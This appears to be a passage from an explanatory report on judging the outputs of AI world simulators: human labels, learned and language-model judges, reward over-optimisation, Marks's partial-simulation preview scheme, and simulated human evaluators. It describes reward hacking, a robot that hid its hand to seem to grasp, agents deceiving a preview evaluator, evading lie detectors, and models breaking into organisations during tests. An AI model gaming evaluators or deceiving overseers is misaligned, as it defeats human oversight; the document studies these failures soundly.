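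Theories of consciousness also disagree about the same system. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a measure of how integrated a system's information is. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports that this theory implies minimal consciousness in current feedforward neural networks, where signals travel in one direction. It also reports an argument that current language agents may already meet the conditions of global workspace theory, on which consciousness depends on sharing information widely within a system. If the overseers turned each theory into a test and admitted anything that at least one test cleared, the test based on integrated information theory could admit agents that global workspace theory identifies as conscious.

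Combining tests in that way is safe only if every test is sound, and a test based on a theory of consciousness is sound only if the theory is true. Since there are rival theories, the overseers should clear an object only when every theory they take seriously implies that it is not conscious. Each additional theory then makes the test safer but leaves more objects undecided.

Characters in a language model's stories are also hard to test. An inspector could look for indicators in the model's design, but the same design produces every character, whether a rock or a widow. The test would therefore clear none of the model's characters if the design has even one indicator, and all of them otherwise.

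Mistakes about consciousness would also come in groups. If the 8,000 undecided residents share a design and each has a 0.55 per cent probability of being conscious, the expected number of conscious residents is 44. But the actual number will probably be either 0 or 8,000, because whatever makes one of them conscious is likely to make them all conscious.

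## Can the criterion be learned from the approvals that humans do give?

Overseers can often recognise an acceptable object even when they cannot write down what makes it acceptable. A model can then learn from their 3,000 verdicts to judge the rest of the town. A *learned evaluator* is a model that developers have trained on human judgements, or instructed in words, to accept or reject objects. Unlike the one-sided tests of the previous section, it usually gives a definite verdict, and it can err either by accepting a bad object or by rejecting a good one.

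### Training an evaluator on comparisons

In the basic method, people approve or reject a sample of objects, a program trains a model to match their decisions as closely as possible, and the model then classifies the remaining objects.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this method to simulated robots and Atari video games. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. From these choices the researchers trained a *reward model*, a learned evaluator that gives a score instead of a yes or no. If R₁ and R₂ are its total scores for two clips, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

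exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Two clips with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, while a clip that leads by 2 points has an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Meanwhile, the agent practises getting higher scores, and people compare new clips of its behaviour.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known experiment, in which a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons. The comparisons took less than an hour of one person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip. On eight standard robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true score. Results on Atari games were more mixed,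 even with 5,500 comparisons.

These experiments showed that a few hundred human judgements can guide a much larger amount of simulated activity. But a comparison establishes only which of two things is better. If the overseers compare two residents who would both defraud people, they can say which is worse, and a reward model can learn to predict their answer, but the overseers should reject both. To turn scores into approvals and rejections, the overseers also have to choose a cut-off, which requires judgements about whether objects are acceptable.

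### How many labels does a model need?

The number of verdicts, or *labels*, that a model needs depends on how many rules it might learn. Let H be the set of candidate rules, and suppose one of them matches the overseers' verdict on every object. The overseers label m objects chosen at random, and the model picks any rule in H that fits all the labels.

A rule that is wrong about more than a share ε of the town fits one random label with probability less than 1 − ε. It therefore fits all m labels with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−εm). There are no more than |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the labels is at most |H| × exp(−εm). To keep this chance at or below δ, it is enough to have

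m = (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

With only one candidate rule, ln |H| is zero, and at 95 per cent confidence the formula becomes the 3/n rule for a clean sample. Choosing among many candidates takes more labels because a poor rule is more likely to be among those that fit them by luck.

Suppose there are 2^100 candidates, the number of rules that 100 bits can encode. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text, so these rules are very simple. Then ln |H| is about 69.3, and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0 for 95 per cent confidence. The table compares this case with what is needed to check one fixed rule, and with a much easier problem that the next paragraphs explain.

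| Error rate | Random labels to check one fixed rule | Random labels to learn one of 2^100 rules | Chosen labels to find a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3,000 | 72,300 | 10 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 72.3 million | 20 |

With 3,000 labels and 2^100 candidate rules, the overseers can guarantee only that the error rate is at most about 2.4 per cent, which allows up to 24,000 wrong verdicts in the town. Squaring the number of candidates to include more complicated rules only about doubles the number of labels needed, but making the error rate a thousand times lower takes a thousand times as many labels.

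The overseers can sometimes do far better by choosing which objects to label. Suppose a chimney is acceptable if it is below a certain height, and the overseers can judge any particular chimney but have never settled on a figure. A program sorts the chimneys by height and asks about the middle one. If the overseers accept it, they will accept every shorter one, so the limit lies in the upper half. Each answer halves the range where the limit can lie, and after 20 answers less than a millionth of the chimneys remain in doubt. The overseers would need to label about three million randomly chosen chimneys to do as well, because nearly all of them would be too far from the limit to narrow the range.

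Both calculations assume that one of the candidate rules is exactly right and that the overseers never make a mistake or change their minds. The formula for random labels also assumes that the objects the model later classifies come from the same population as the labelled ones. If none of the 2^100 rules is exactly right, measuring every rule's error rate to within one in a thousand takes about 36.5 million labels by the standard bound, rather than 72,300.

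The threshold example depends on even more favourable conditions. Acceptability has to depend on a single quantity that the program can already measure, and the answers have to be correct, because one early mistake would rule out the half that contains the limit. At the opposite extreme, suppose exactly one object in the town is bad and nothing about it stands out. Each question then rules out only the object it is about, so choosing questions carefully is no better than choosing at random.

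Christiano and colleagues tried a practical version of this approach. They trained three reward models on different samples of the same labels, then asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make some mistakes however clear the choice is.

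The formula greatly overestimates how many labels neural networks need. A small language model with 600 million 16-bit parameters can encode so many rules that, by the formula, it would need about 6.7 trillion labels to reach an error rate of one in a thousand. Networks of that size become useful evaluators after training on a few hundred thousand comparisons or fewer. But researchers have observed this only on the objects they tested, and it does not guarantee that the evaluators will judge other objects correctly.

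### Judges instructed in words

Because language models have already learned a lot about human preferences, by 2025 and 2026 many developers were making evaluators by writing instructions for a model. Overseers might tell the model to reject any letter that contains a password, or any exercise that refers to a missing file. They then compare its verdicts with their own on a sample of objects and revise the instructions where the two differ. Human labels now serve mainly to check the evaluator rather than to teach it everything.

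Checking a criterion takes fewer labels than learning one. If the overseers write one set of instructions and the judge agrees with all 3,000 of their labels, the 3/n rule limits its error rate to about 0.1 per cent. If they write 20 sets in advance and keep one that agrees with every label, the limit is about 0.2 per cent. But if they keep rewriting the instructions to fix the mistakes they find, they could have arrived at any of far more than 20 sets, and the same labels no longer provide an unbiased test. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends evaluating the final system against human judgements held back from training.

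A judge with an error rate of 0.1 per cent may also accept a much larger share of the bad objects. If 1 per cent of the town is bad, a random sample of 3,000 objects contains about 30 bad ones. A judge that correctly rejects all 30 may still accept almost 10 per cent of the town's 10,000 bad objects. The overseers would learn more about false acceptances from a sample with more bad objects, but they would first have to find or make them, which is unwise if the objects are residents who break into real computers.

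Language-model judges also have biases. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), a paper on generating exercises for agents, cites earlier findings that such judges can favour an answer because of its position in a list, because it is long, or because the judge's own model wrote it. The last bias is a particular problem when the simulator and the judge are the same language model. Overseers can randomise the order of objects and limit their length, but self-preference is harder to remove because it may reflect the model's standard for a good object.

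### Agreement among judges

Since human labels are scarce, researchers can test judges against each other or against themselves. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* for Agent World Model, software that generated 1,000 simulated applications, such as shops and travel services, in which agents practise using tools. A language model judges whether an agent has completed its task by reading the record of the agent's actions and the output of a program that compares the application's database before and after the attempt.

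The researchers took 100 of these records and had each of three models judge every record five times:

| Judge | Same verdict all five times (completed or not) | Agreement between pairs of verdicts (completed or not) | Same verdict all five times (four categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8% | 95.5% | 82.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% | 91.8% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76.3% | 88.1% | 69.5% |

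The four categories are full completion, partial completion, agent error and environment fault. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge is reliable enough for training, and that high agreement across models indicates that the judge's instructions capture real task completion.

The figures compare each judge with its own earlier verdicts, so they measure only how much chance affects the result. Consistency matters because an agent can't learn much from a reward that changes whenever the judge runs again. But a judge that always answered "completed" would score 100 per cent in every column. To find out whether a judge is right, the researchers would have to compare its verdicts with those of people who had examined the same records carefully.

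In another part of the same study, two judges, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated 100 of the environments from 1 to 5 and differed widely on whether each environment provided all the tools its tasks required. GPT-5.1 gave an average of 3.65 and Claude gave 4.98. GPT-5.1 reported bugs in 74 per cent of the environments and Claude in 83 per cent. At least one judge's ratings must therefore differ from what a careful person would conclude.

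Judges that agree may share a mistake. Suppose three judges are each wrong about 5 per cent of objects. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 0.7 per cent of the time. If they all misjudge the same objects, the vote is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and because it is unanimous, the overseers have no sign of the errors. The judges' errors are unlikely to be independent if they learned from much of the same text.

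A judge can also make the same errors as the simulator. In Agent World Model, GPT-5 wrote the environments, the success criteria and the checking programs, and also served as the judge during training. If GPT-5 is wrong about how refunds work, it may build a shop with the wrong refund rule, write a test that expects that rule, and then approve an agent for following it. A second model from another company might detect the error, but only if it doesn't make the same one.

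### New kinds of object

If the overseers labelled only bakeries and schools, and the simulator later produces stock exchanges, the evaluator will still give verdicts on them. Several rules may fit all the labels for bakeries and schools but give different verdicts on everything else, and the labels don't determine which of these rules the evaluator has learned.

Christiano and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they collected all their labels at the start of training. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the early clips did not cover. In the table tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

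In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a proposal on Arbital, the agent usually takes the action it has chosen, but with a small probability it submits the action to a person, who scores it. The agent learns to choose actions that would score well if a person reviewed them. Because these random reviews continue as the agent learns, the scores cover its current behavior.

Random review is good at catching new kinds of object that have become common, but it will usually miss rare ones. The proposal also includes the caveat that people can learn from and correct failures only when the failures are not catastrophic. Overseers could instead set aside any object on which several evaluators disagree, as in the KWIK method. This works when an object's unfamiliarity leads the evaluators to different judgments, but evaluators trained on the same labels may all make the same wrong guess.

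### The selection effect

An evaluator's approvals can become less reliable when the simulator proposes a larger share of bad objects, even if the evaluator's error rates stay the same. Suppose the evaluator accepts 90 per cent of good objects and 2 per cent of bad ones. If 100 of every 1,000 proposed objects are bad, it accepts 810 good objects and 2 bad ones, so about 0.25 per cent of the accepted objects are bad. If 900 of every 1,000 are bad, it accepts 90 good objects and 18 bad ones, so about 17 per cent of the accepted objects are bad.

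In general, if a share b of the proposals is bad, the share of bad objects among those accepted is

0.02b / (0.02b + 0.9(1 − b)).

The evaluator is 45 times as likely to accept a good object as a bad one, so acceptance always divides the odds that an object is bad by 45. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 405, and odds of 9 to 1 become 1 to 5. To bring the share of bad objects among those accepted back down to 0.25 per cent when 90 per cent of proposals are bad, the overseers would need an evaluator that accepts only about 0.025 per cent of bad objects, which is 81 times stricter.

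The share of bad proposals can change, for example when the overseers ask the simulator for more dangerous scenes or replace it with a new version. An evaluator's accuracy on last year's test objects therefore doesn't determine how safe its current approvals are. To measure that, the overseers have to check a sample of the objects it now accepts.

The calculation also assumes that the 2 per cent rate stays fixed, but repeated attempts can raise it. If a simulator can resubmit a rejected object with small changes, and each version of a bad object has an independent 2 per cent chance of getting in, the chance that at least one of 100 versions gets in is about 87 per cent. The versions would not be fully independent, so the true figure could be lower, but a simulator that learns from each rejection might need fewer than 100 attempts.

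### Optimising against an evaluator

An evaluator's mistakes can matter much more if developers train the simulator to get high scores. Suppose one in 100,000 of the simulator's letters contains an odd phrase that makes the evaluator score the letter above any good one, though people would reject it. If the simulator writes ten letters and keeps the one with the highest score, it will keep an odd letter about once in 10,000 attempts. If it writes a million letters instead, it will keep an odd one almost every time.

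In this form of Goodhart's law, which researchers call *over-optimisation*, an evaluator's scores keep rising while the quality people care about falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained other reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against those reward models, and tracked the gold model's scores for the results.

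They measured the pressure by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, K, which increases as a model's outputs move away from those of the original model. For the method of writing N outputs and keeping the best, the usual formula is

K = log N − (N − 1)/N,

which gives about 1.4 for N = 10 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The gold score at first rose roughly in proportion to √K, then levelled off and fell, while the score from the trained reward model continued to diverge from it. Larger language models performed better overall but over-optimised to a similar extent. The researchers also tried penalising the model for moving away from the original, a standard precaution, and found no measurable improvement in the gold score for a given K.

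The 2022 study did not find a clear law for how the amount of labelled data affects all this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the evaluator, the greatest possible gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

√(min{log M, K}).

The two terms set separate limits. A simulator can't improve much if it stays close to its original outputs, however good the evaluator is, and moving further away can't improve it beyond what the comparisons support. The proof covers a simplified model in which the true qualities of outputs are independent draws from a bell curve. Experiments to test the result used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest evaluator, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of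 the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M. The pattern also held, though slightly less closely, when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

Under this law, the gain grows very slowly as labels are added. If the gain is exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing the town's 3,000 labels to 3,000,000 raises it by only about 36 per cent. Doubling it would take 3,000^4 labels, or about 81 trillion. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with log M. For a simulator that keeps the best of N outputs, K is close to log N − 1 when N is large, so this means increasing N roughly in proportion to the number of labels.

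Both studies use a model's score as the "true" quality, not a human judgement, and Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences as future work. Both also measure average quality, which can rise while a few outputs become very bad, so these laws are a poor guide to objects that can do serious harm.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites evidence that more capable agents often exploit flaws in a reward more effectively, but also a study in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. That study trained its models directly on people's comparisons, without a separate evaluator. It is therefore hard to predict from size alone whether a better simulator will be more or less of a problem for the evaluator that checks it.

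Several remedies help to some extent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes using several reward models together, so that disagreement among them signals uncertainty. The simulator then gains less by exploiting one model's quirks, but it can still exploit quirks that all the models share. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the evaluator on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less. The same survey reports that judges that reason at length before answering did better on ordinary tests than judges that answer immediately, but this advantage shrank and often reversed once developers trained a model against the judges. Overseers therefore have to test an evaluator under optimisation before choosing it, since a high score on a fixed set of objects may be misleading.

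### Bad objects under good ones

More labels don't solve the problem of Marks's deceitful box, described in *Higher Dimension Cartesian Objects and Aligning ‘Tiling Simulators’*. If a person sees only the top layer, an evaluator trained on that person's approvals learns to approve deceitful boxes too.

Suppose the overseers judge sealed letters by the envelope, x, without seeing the contents, z. They want a criterion that gives the informed verdict, g(x, z), but their labels record only their verdict on the envelope, f(x). Two letters with the same envelope get the same label even if one is a birthday greeting and the other contains a bank's password. With enough labels, a model can match f so closely that its error rate, as defined by the formula, approaches zero. But a model that matches f accepts every dangerous letter whose envelope looks harmless. Giving the model access to the contents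 is not enough by itself, because training on these labels still rewards it for ignoring the contents.

Training can also make the remaining faults harder to notice. Suppose that 10,000 of the town's objects are bad, 9,000 with faults that overseers can see and 1,000 with hidden ones. If training removes all the visible faults, the overseers will find nothing wrong in their next sample, just as if training had removed every fault, although 1,000 bad objects remain. If the simulator learns from approvals, a change that hides a fault also gets as much approval as one that removes it.

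Something like this happened in the early experiments, though the robot did not plan it. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and people approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. They could do so because they had noticed the trick and knew what information was missing.

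Agent World Model contains a similar case. An agent had to add a session to an existing event, but after a misleading error it created a duplicate event and added the session to that. Each later step succeeded, so a judge that read only the record of actions could have marked the task complete. The program that compared the database before and after the task showed that the original event had not changed. Wang, Xu and colleagues use this case to argue that judges should get evidence from the environment as well as the agent's account of its actions.

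The more thoroughly overseers inspect each object, the fewer they can inspect. If opening and studying a letter takes 30 times as long as looking at its envelope, they can study 100 letters or glance at 3,000. If they found no faults on 3,000 envelopes, they could conclude that at most about 0.1 per cent of letters have visible faults, but they could put no limit on the share with dangerous contents. Finding no faults in 100 opened letters would let them limit both shares, though only to about 3 per cent. The smaller sample may be more useful if hidden faults are more serious, and an evaluator can learn about the contents only from that sample's labels. A later section considers how AI systems could help people inspect more.

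Tools for detecting deception may also help. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* summarises a recent preprint in which overseers had a lie detector that caught 99 per cent of lies. The rate of undetected deception was still 34 per cent for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14 per cent for one with 405 billion. The rate fell reliably with model size only if the detector caught at least 80 per cent of lies, and this trend was sensitive to changes in the kinds of input.

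Even complete access to a resident's program may not help overseers judge whether it is suffering, because without an agreed account of what suffering is, they would not know which label to give.

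## Can a partial simulation show what the full one would contain?

An evaluator needs something to judge, but simulating a dangerous resident's full life would already do the harm the overseers want to prevent. Marks proposes running a smaller version first and using it to predict the full one.

Marks described this scheme in a post, *Partial Simulation Extrapolation*, and formalized it in the 2024 paper as a way around the Löbian obstacle. The paper compares it to choosing a birthday present by imagining how a friend would react. The imagined version of the friend is crude, lasts a few seconds and can't affect anyone, but it may still be a good guide to what the real friend would like.

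### The scheme step by step

The scheme uses a weaker simulator, P, and a stronger one, S. A user writes a prompt, p, and the system adds a standing condition, c, which describes in general terms the outcomes people prefer. The system then proceeds as follows.

1. P runs p + c and produces a partial simulation.
2. A second copy of P receives the record of that simulation and the original prompt. It simulates an evaluator, E, such as a group of competent people trained to analyse these records.
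3. The evaluator returns 1 if it judges that the full simulation would be safe, and 0 otherwise.
4. S runs p + c only if the evaluator returned 1.

The post suggests that the evaluator check whether a capable hostile force is manipulating events in the simulated world, whether the simulated agents know that their world is a simulation, and whether the full run would be useful. If the evaluator outputs 0, the system can still give the user the partial simulation's output, or rewrite the prompt until it passes, though repeated attempts make a false acceptance more likely.

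Marks considered having S simulate the evaluator too, but a failure in that simulation could be catastrophic. P does not have to share human values, and Marks thinks it should probably have no conditioning at all. A model not trained on approvals has at least not learned from them to hide bad objects under good ones. Using one small P for many stronger simulators could also reduce the cost.

### What a preview leaves out

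Marks names three things a partial simulation can reduce. The first is *fidelity*, or detail. The second is completeness. A *fragmented* simulation leaves out some of the agents, or part of one agent's thinking. The third is *time-to-live*, how long a simulacrum runs in real time. Reducing it is meant to keep the simulacrum from carrying out enough steps of computation to do anything dangerous.

Suppose a user asks the stronger simulator for a laboratory where ten researchers spend 30 days developing a vaccine. The overseers first have the weaker simulator run two of the researchers for one simulated day. This preview would reveal faults that appear on the first day and don't depend on the other eight researchers. For example, the laboratory might have no equipment, or one of the two researchers might ask for internet access that morning.

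The preview would reveal much less about anything that depends on the missing people or days. If one unidentified researcher intends to steal a dangerous sample, there is a 20 per cent chance that he is one of the two researchers, out of ten, in the preview. If he is equally likely to act on any of the 30 days, the chance of seeing the theft in a one-day preview is one in 150. If the theft needs two particular researchers, the chance that the preview includes both is one in 45, because ten people form 45 pairs.

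The overseers could preview every pair of researchers, but if three of them conspired, no preview would include all three. The overseers also can't just start a preview on day 17, because what happens then depends on the previous 16 days. They would have to invent those days or simulate them, and simulating them would lose most of the time saved.

Cutting detail from a simulation mainly hides what its characters are able to do. If the researchers simulated by the weaker simulator don't know enough biology to make a virus more dangerous, their failure is no evidence about what the stronger simulator's researchers could do. A failed attempt would still reveal an intention, so the evaluator should look at what the characters try to do as well as what they achieve.

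The characters may also be different people, since they can change from one run of a prompt to the next. Each preview samples a laboratory from the weaker simulator, but the full run draws its laboratory from the stronger one. After 100 previews with no visible problems, the 3/n rule would put the share of the weaker simulator's previews that go visibly wrong at no more than about 3 per cent. That limit would not apply to the stronger simulator's laboratories unless somebody had shown that the two simulators behave alike.

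### Is the preview itself safe?

Marks argues that a sufficiently weak simulator cannot produce a simulacrum complex enough to be a serious threat. The paper's example of such a simulator is GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which appeared safe in use. Marks expected to be able to say the same of stronger models later, since companies would almost certainly release them anyway.

The first part of this argument still looks reasonable in 2026 for a model of GPT-4's strength that produces only text and has no tools, but the second part looks weaker. The Anthropic models that broke into real organisations during tests show that a current model can do harm when it has tools and a way out, so a model isn't necessarily safe to use for previews just because a company has released it. The overseers can use an older, weaker model instead, but its previews will be less like what the stronger simulator would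 produce. In 2024 Marks asked whether GPT-4 could judge simulacra for the next generation of models, and judging them for models several generations later is harder.

Weakness is also no guarantee against suffering during the preview, because nobody knows how weak a simulator must be to rule it out.

### Could a simulated agent deceive the evaluator?

Marks considers a corrupted preview the most obvious way for the scheme to fail, but thinks it very unlikely. A simulated agent that wanted to mislead the evaluator would have to infer four things:

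- that it is in a fragmented or simplified simulation,
- that a complete simulation may follow,
- that this depends on the approval of an unknown supervisor, and
- that the complete version of itself will have goals close enough to its own to be worth helping.

These inferences aren't independent, so an agent with a 10 per cent chance of making each one could make all four more often than the once in 10,000 times that independence would imply. Anyone who has read a description of the scheme knows that previews are simplified, that a full run may follow and that an evaluator decides. Marks's paper has been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on it, and a character can draw on whatever the model that plays it has learned. The fourth inference may not be difficult either, because both simulators receive the same prompt. If the prompt describes a thief, the thief in the preview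 can reasonably expect the thief in the full run to want the same things.

A bad agent may also pass without making any of these inferences. A swindler who behaves honestly until somebody gives him the keys to the safe would pass a one-day preview even if he didn't know it was a preview. The record can also be misleading without any agent planning it. If a character concludes in a memo that outside inspectors judged the laboratory to be safe, the evaluator reads the memo as part of the record and may repeat its conclusion.

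Marks replies that the evaluator might notice signs of tampering, depending on how capable it is compared with the agent. In this scheme the same model plays both roles, so the evaluator has no obvious advantage. Marks also argues that an agent able to reach the real world by deceiving a supervisor could probably influence the world more directly. That is plausible for a very powerful agent, but the swindler only needs the evaluator to give one wrong verdict.

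### The failures Marks expects

The paper describes two ways the scheme could approve unsafe simulations or reject safe ones. One is a *weak evaluator*. The weaker simulator is not guaranteed to produce a faithful smaller version of a complicated agent, and if it misrepresents the agent, the evaluator judges an inaccurate version of it.

The other is an abrupt change at higher complexity. An agent's ability to get what it wants may not grow smoothly as the simulation becomes more complex. For example, an agent that becomes able to improve itself might then behave very differently from how it did in the preview.

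Steady improvement in a character's skills can look like a sudden jump. Suppose that breaking into a computer takes ten steps, all of which must succeed. A character who succeeds at each step half the time breaks in about once in 1,000 attempts, so a handful of previews would probably show no break-ins. If the success rate for each step rises to 90 per cent, the character breaks in on 35 per cent of attempts, and if it rises to 99 per cent, on 90 per cent of attempts. An evaluator could see the danger growing by measuring each step separately, but would have little warning if it recorded only completed break-ins.

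Marks mentions *grokking* as a hint that real models change suddenly. In grokking, a neural network that has begun to fit its training examples too closely switches to a more general method. But the paper adds that this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network had been learning the general method all along. How often such changes occur would determine how well the scheme works, not whether it works.

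Marks writes that even an ideal version of the scheme would give no theoretical guarantee, and that filtering out dangerous worlds "is not a good long term solution". A model should be safe from its initial training onwards, without a separate filter. The filter might still reduce the risk while researchers use AI to develop something better.

### From small models and short runs to large and long ones

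Neither the post nor the paper reports an experiment, and nobody appears to have published a direct test of the scheme since, so the evidence is still indirect. Researchers could run a modest test with two existing models and no tools. They could give both models the same few hundred scenes, have the weaker model predict which of the stronger model's scenes would contain fraud, and then run them all to count the errors.

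Some of the evidence comes from research that uses language models to imitate particular people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, first posted in 2024 and later revised to use a newer model, Park, Zou and colleagues collected two-hour interviews and survey answers from 1,052 American adults. They had language models predict how each person had answered other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Claude Opus 5.5, the main model, gave the person's answer 72.8 per cent of the time. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, did so 69.0 per cent of the time from the same information.

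That is encouraging for previews, but the figures compare each model with people, while the scheme requires the smaller model to predict the larger one. The two models could agree on as many as 96 per cent of the answers, or on only about 42 per cent if they made their errors on different questions.

Models can also differ in the kind of error they make. When Park and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only demographic facts, its simulated people varied only 70 per cent as much as real people. The older GPT-4o showed little of this fault. An overseer who used GPT-4o to preview a population simulated by Opus 5.5 would have had little warning of the missing variation.

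When the researchers randomly removed 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy in the interview-only condition fell only slightly, from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. This suggests that a preview may not need a full biography of every character. It doesn't show that a preview can be short, because the simulated people answered survey questions rather than living through a month of events.

Longer runs change the relationships between characters. *Generative Agents* (2023) followed 25 characters in a simulated town for two game days. The share of pairs who knew each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs to about 222. A preview that stopped near the beginning would have shown a town where most people didn't know one another, so few could yet conspire, quarrel or spread a rumour. The characters themselves may also change. *MicroVerse* (2026) introduces a way to measure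 how far the identities that characters write for themselves drift during long simulations.

The forecasts of rare failures described earlier don't fill this gap, because they concern a single model, while Marks's scheme has to extrapolate from one model to another.

### How well do models imitate human judges?

Marks suggests that the weaker simulator imitate competent people, so the evaluator is also a simulation. The reliability of its verdict therefore depends partly on how closely a language model can reproduce human judgement.

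Language models can predict people's average responses very well in familiar situations. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in average effects across 70 American experiments, after adjustment for measurement error. In another study, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings, where 1 is perfect.

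Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that this second result depended on familiar wording. They altered the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by changing a few words, or even a single letter. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", which people rated −2.94 on average (negative numbers mean immoral). When "shame" became "shave", people's average rose to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's rating moved only from −3.9 to −3.82. When someone closed a lift door on an elderly mosquito instead of an elderly neighbour, people's average rose from −2.36 to 1.22, but the model still rated the act −3.28.

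GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and it did respond to some of the changes. Its rating rose slightly more than people's did when a person took a wounded soldier's hand instead of breaking it. A newer model might detect the mosquito. But Marks's scheme deliberately uses a weaker simulator, and a dangerous laboratory protocol may differ from a harmless one by a single word.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of *digital twins*, which are language models instructed to answer as particular people. It reports 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Each twin had one person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions, and the person and the twin then answered the same study questions. The researchers defined accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the person's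 and the twin's answers, measured as a share of the answer scale.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The detailed personal information improved accuracy by only 0.014 over a model that knew nothing about the person. It helped more in predicting which people would give higher answers than others, but the correlation was still weak. Replacing the main model, GPT-4.1, with newer ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the results overall.

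Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. They calculated that the average of about ten randomly chosen people would be roughly as accurate. Each study already used hundreds of twins, and the twins share the error, so adding more simulated judges would not remove it.

Some of the errors were systematic. The twins tended to describe technology as a safe tool under human control, and their answers were more accepting of algorithmic hiring than those of the people they imitated. If simulated overseers had the same bias, they might approve simulated AI agents too readily. The twins' answers also reflected facts that their human counterparts did not know, and the twins did worse on questions where one answer was more socially desirable.

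Park and colleagues obtained better results. Their model matched participants' survey answers 72.8 per cent of the time, which was not far from the practical limit, because participants repeated their answers only 79.5 per cent of the time when asked again two weeks later. The model's answers also matched the individual's more often than a generic simulation's, the reverse of what Peng and colleagues had found. But in economic games with real money, the simulations were no better than guessing the average choice for everyone. In five experiments, the simulated effects correlated with the real ones but were typically about five times too large.

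The difference may come from the newer model and the interviews, or from the questions. The General Social Survey is famous, and a model's training text could include discussions of its results, whereas many of the questions in the digital twin study were new. Overseers need verdicts on objects that nobody has judged before, so their task is closer to the digital twin study. Neither study asked people to judge the contents of a simulated world.

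Developers often give a simulated judge much less information than either study did. The prompts in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), for example, include only a rater's gender, race, age and education. When Park and colleagues' simulations had only demographic facts, they were right 60.4 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than always choosing the most common answer (59.3 per cent).

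Telling the model to imitate experts is not a reliable remedy. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that instructions such as "You are a world-class physics expert" did not reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions, and that instructions to pose as a layperson or a child often reduced it. If the weaker simulator lacks the information that two chemicals are dangerous together, its simulated chemist will probably lack it too.

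Sometimes people also agree so little that a model has little shared judgment to imitate. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), people rated scenarios of harm from AI for severity, magnitude and plausibility. Their average reliability, a measure of how much raters agree, was 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If that figure describes a single rater, the standard formula for averaging implies that about 53 people would have to rate each scenario for the average rating to reach a reliability of 0.8. A model could be trained to predict that average, but with only a few ratings per scenario, most of the variation in its training data would come from differences between the raters.

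## What do the systems that generate simulated worlds use today, and how well does it work?

Developers who generate environments by the thousand usually combine several checks, starting with those that take the least computation. A program checks that the environment runs and follows simple rules, such as that no two solid objects overlap. A script or an agent then attempts the task, and the environment stays only if this *trial solution* succeeds. A language model judges what the rules can't express, such as whether a kitchen looks like a kitchen. The software repairs or discards whatever fails, and people examine a small sample of the rest.

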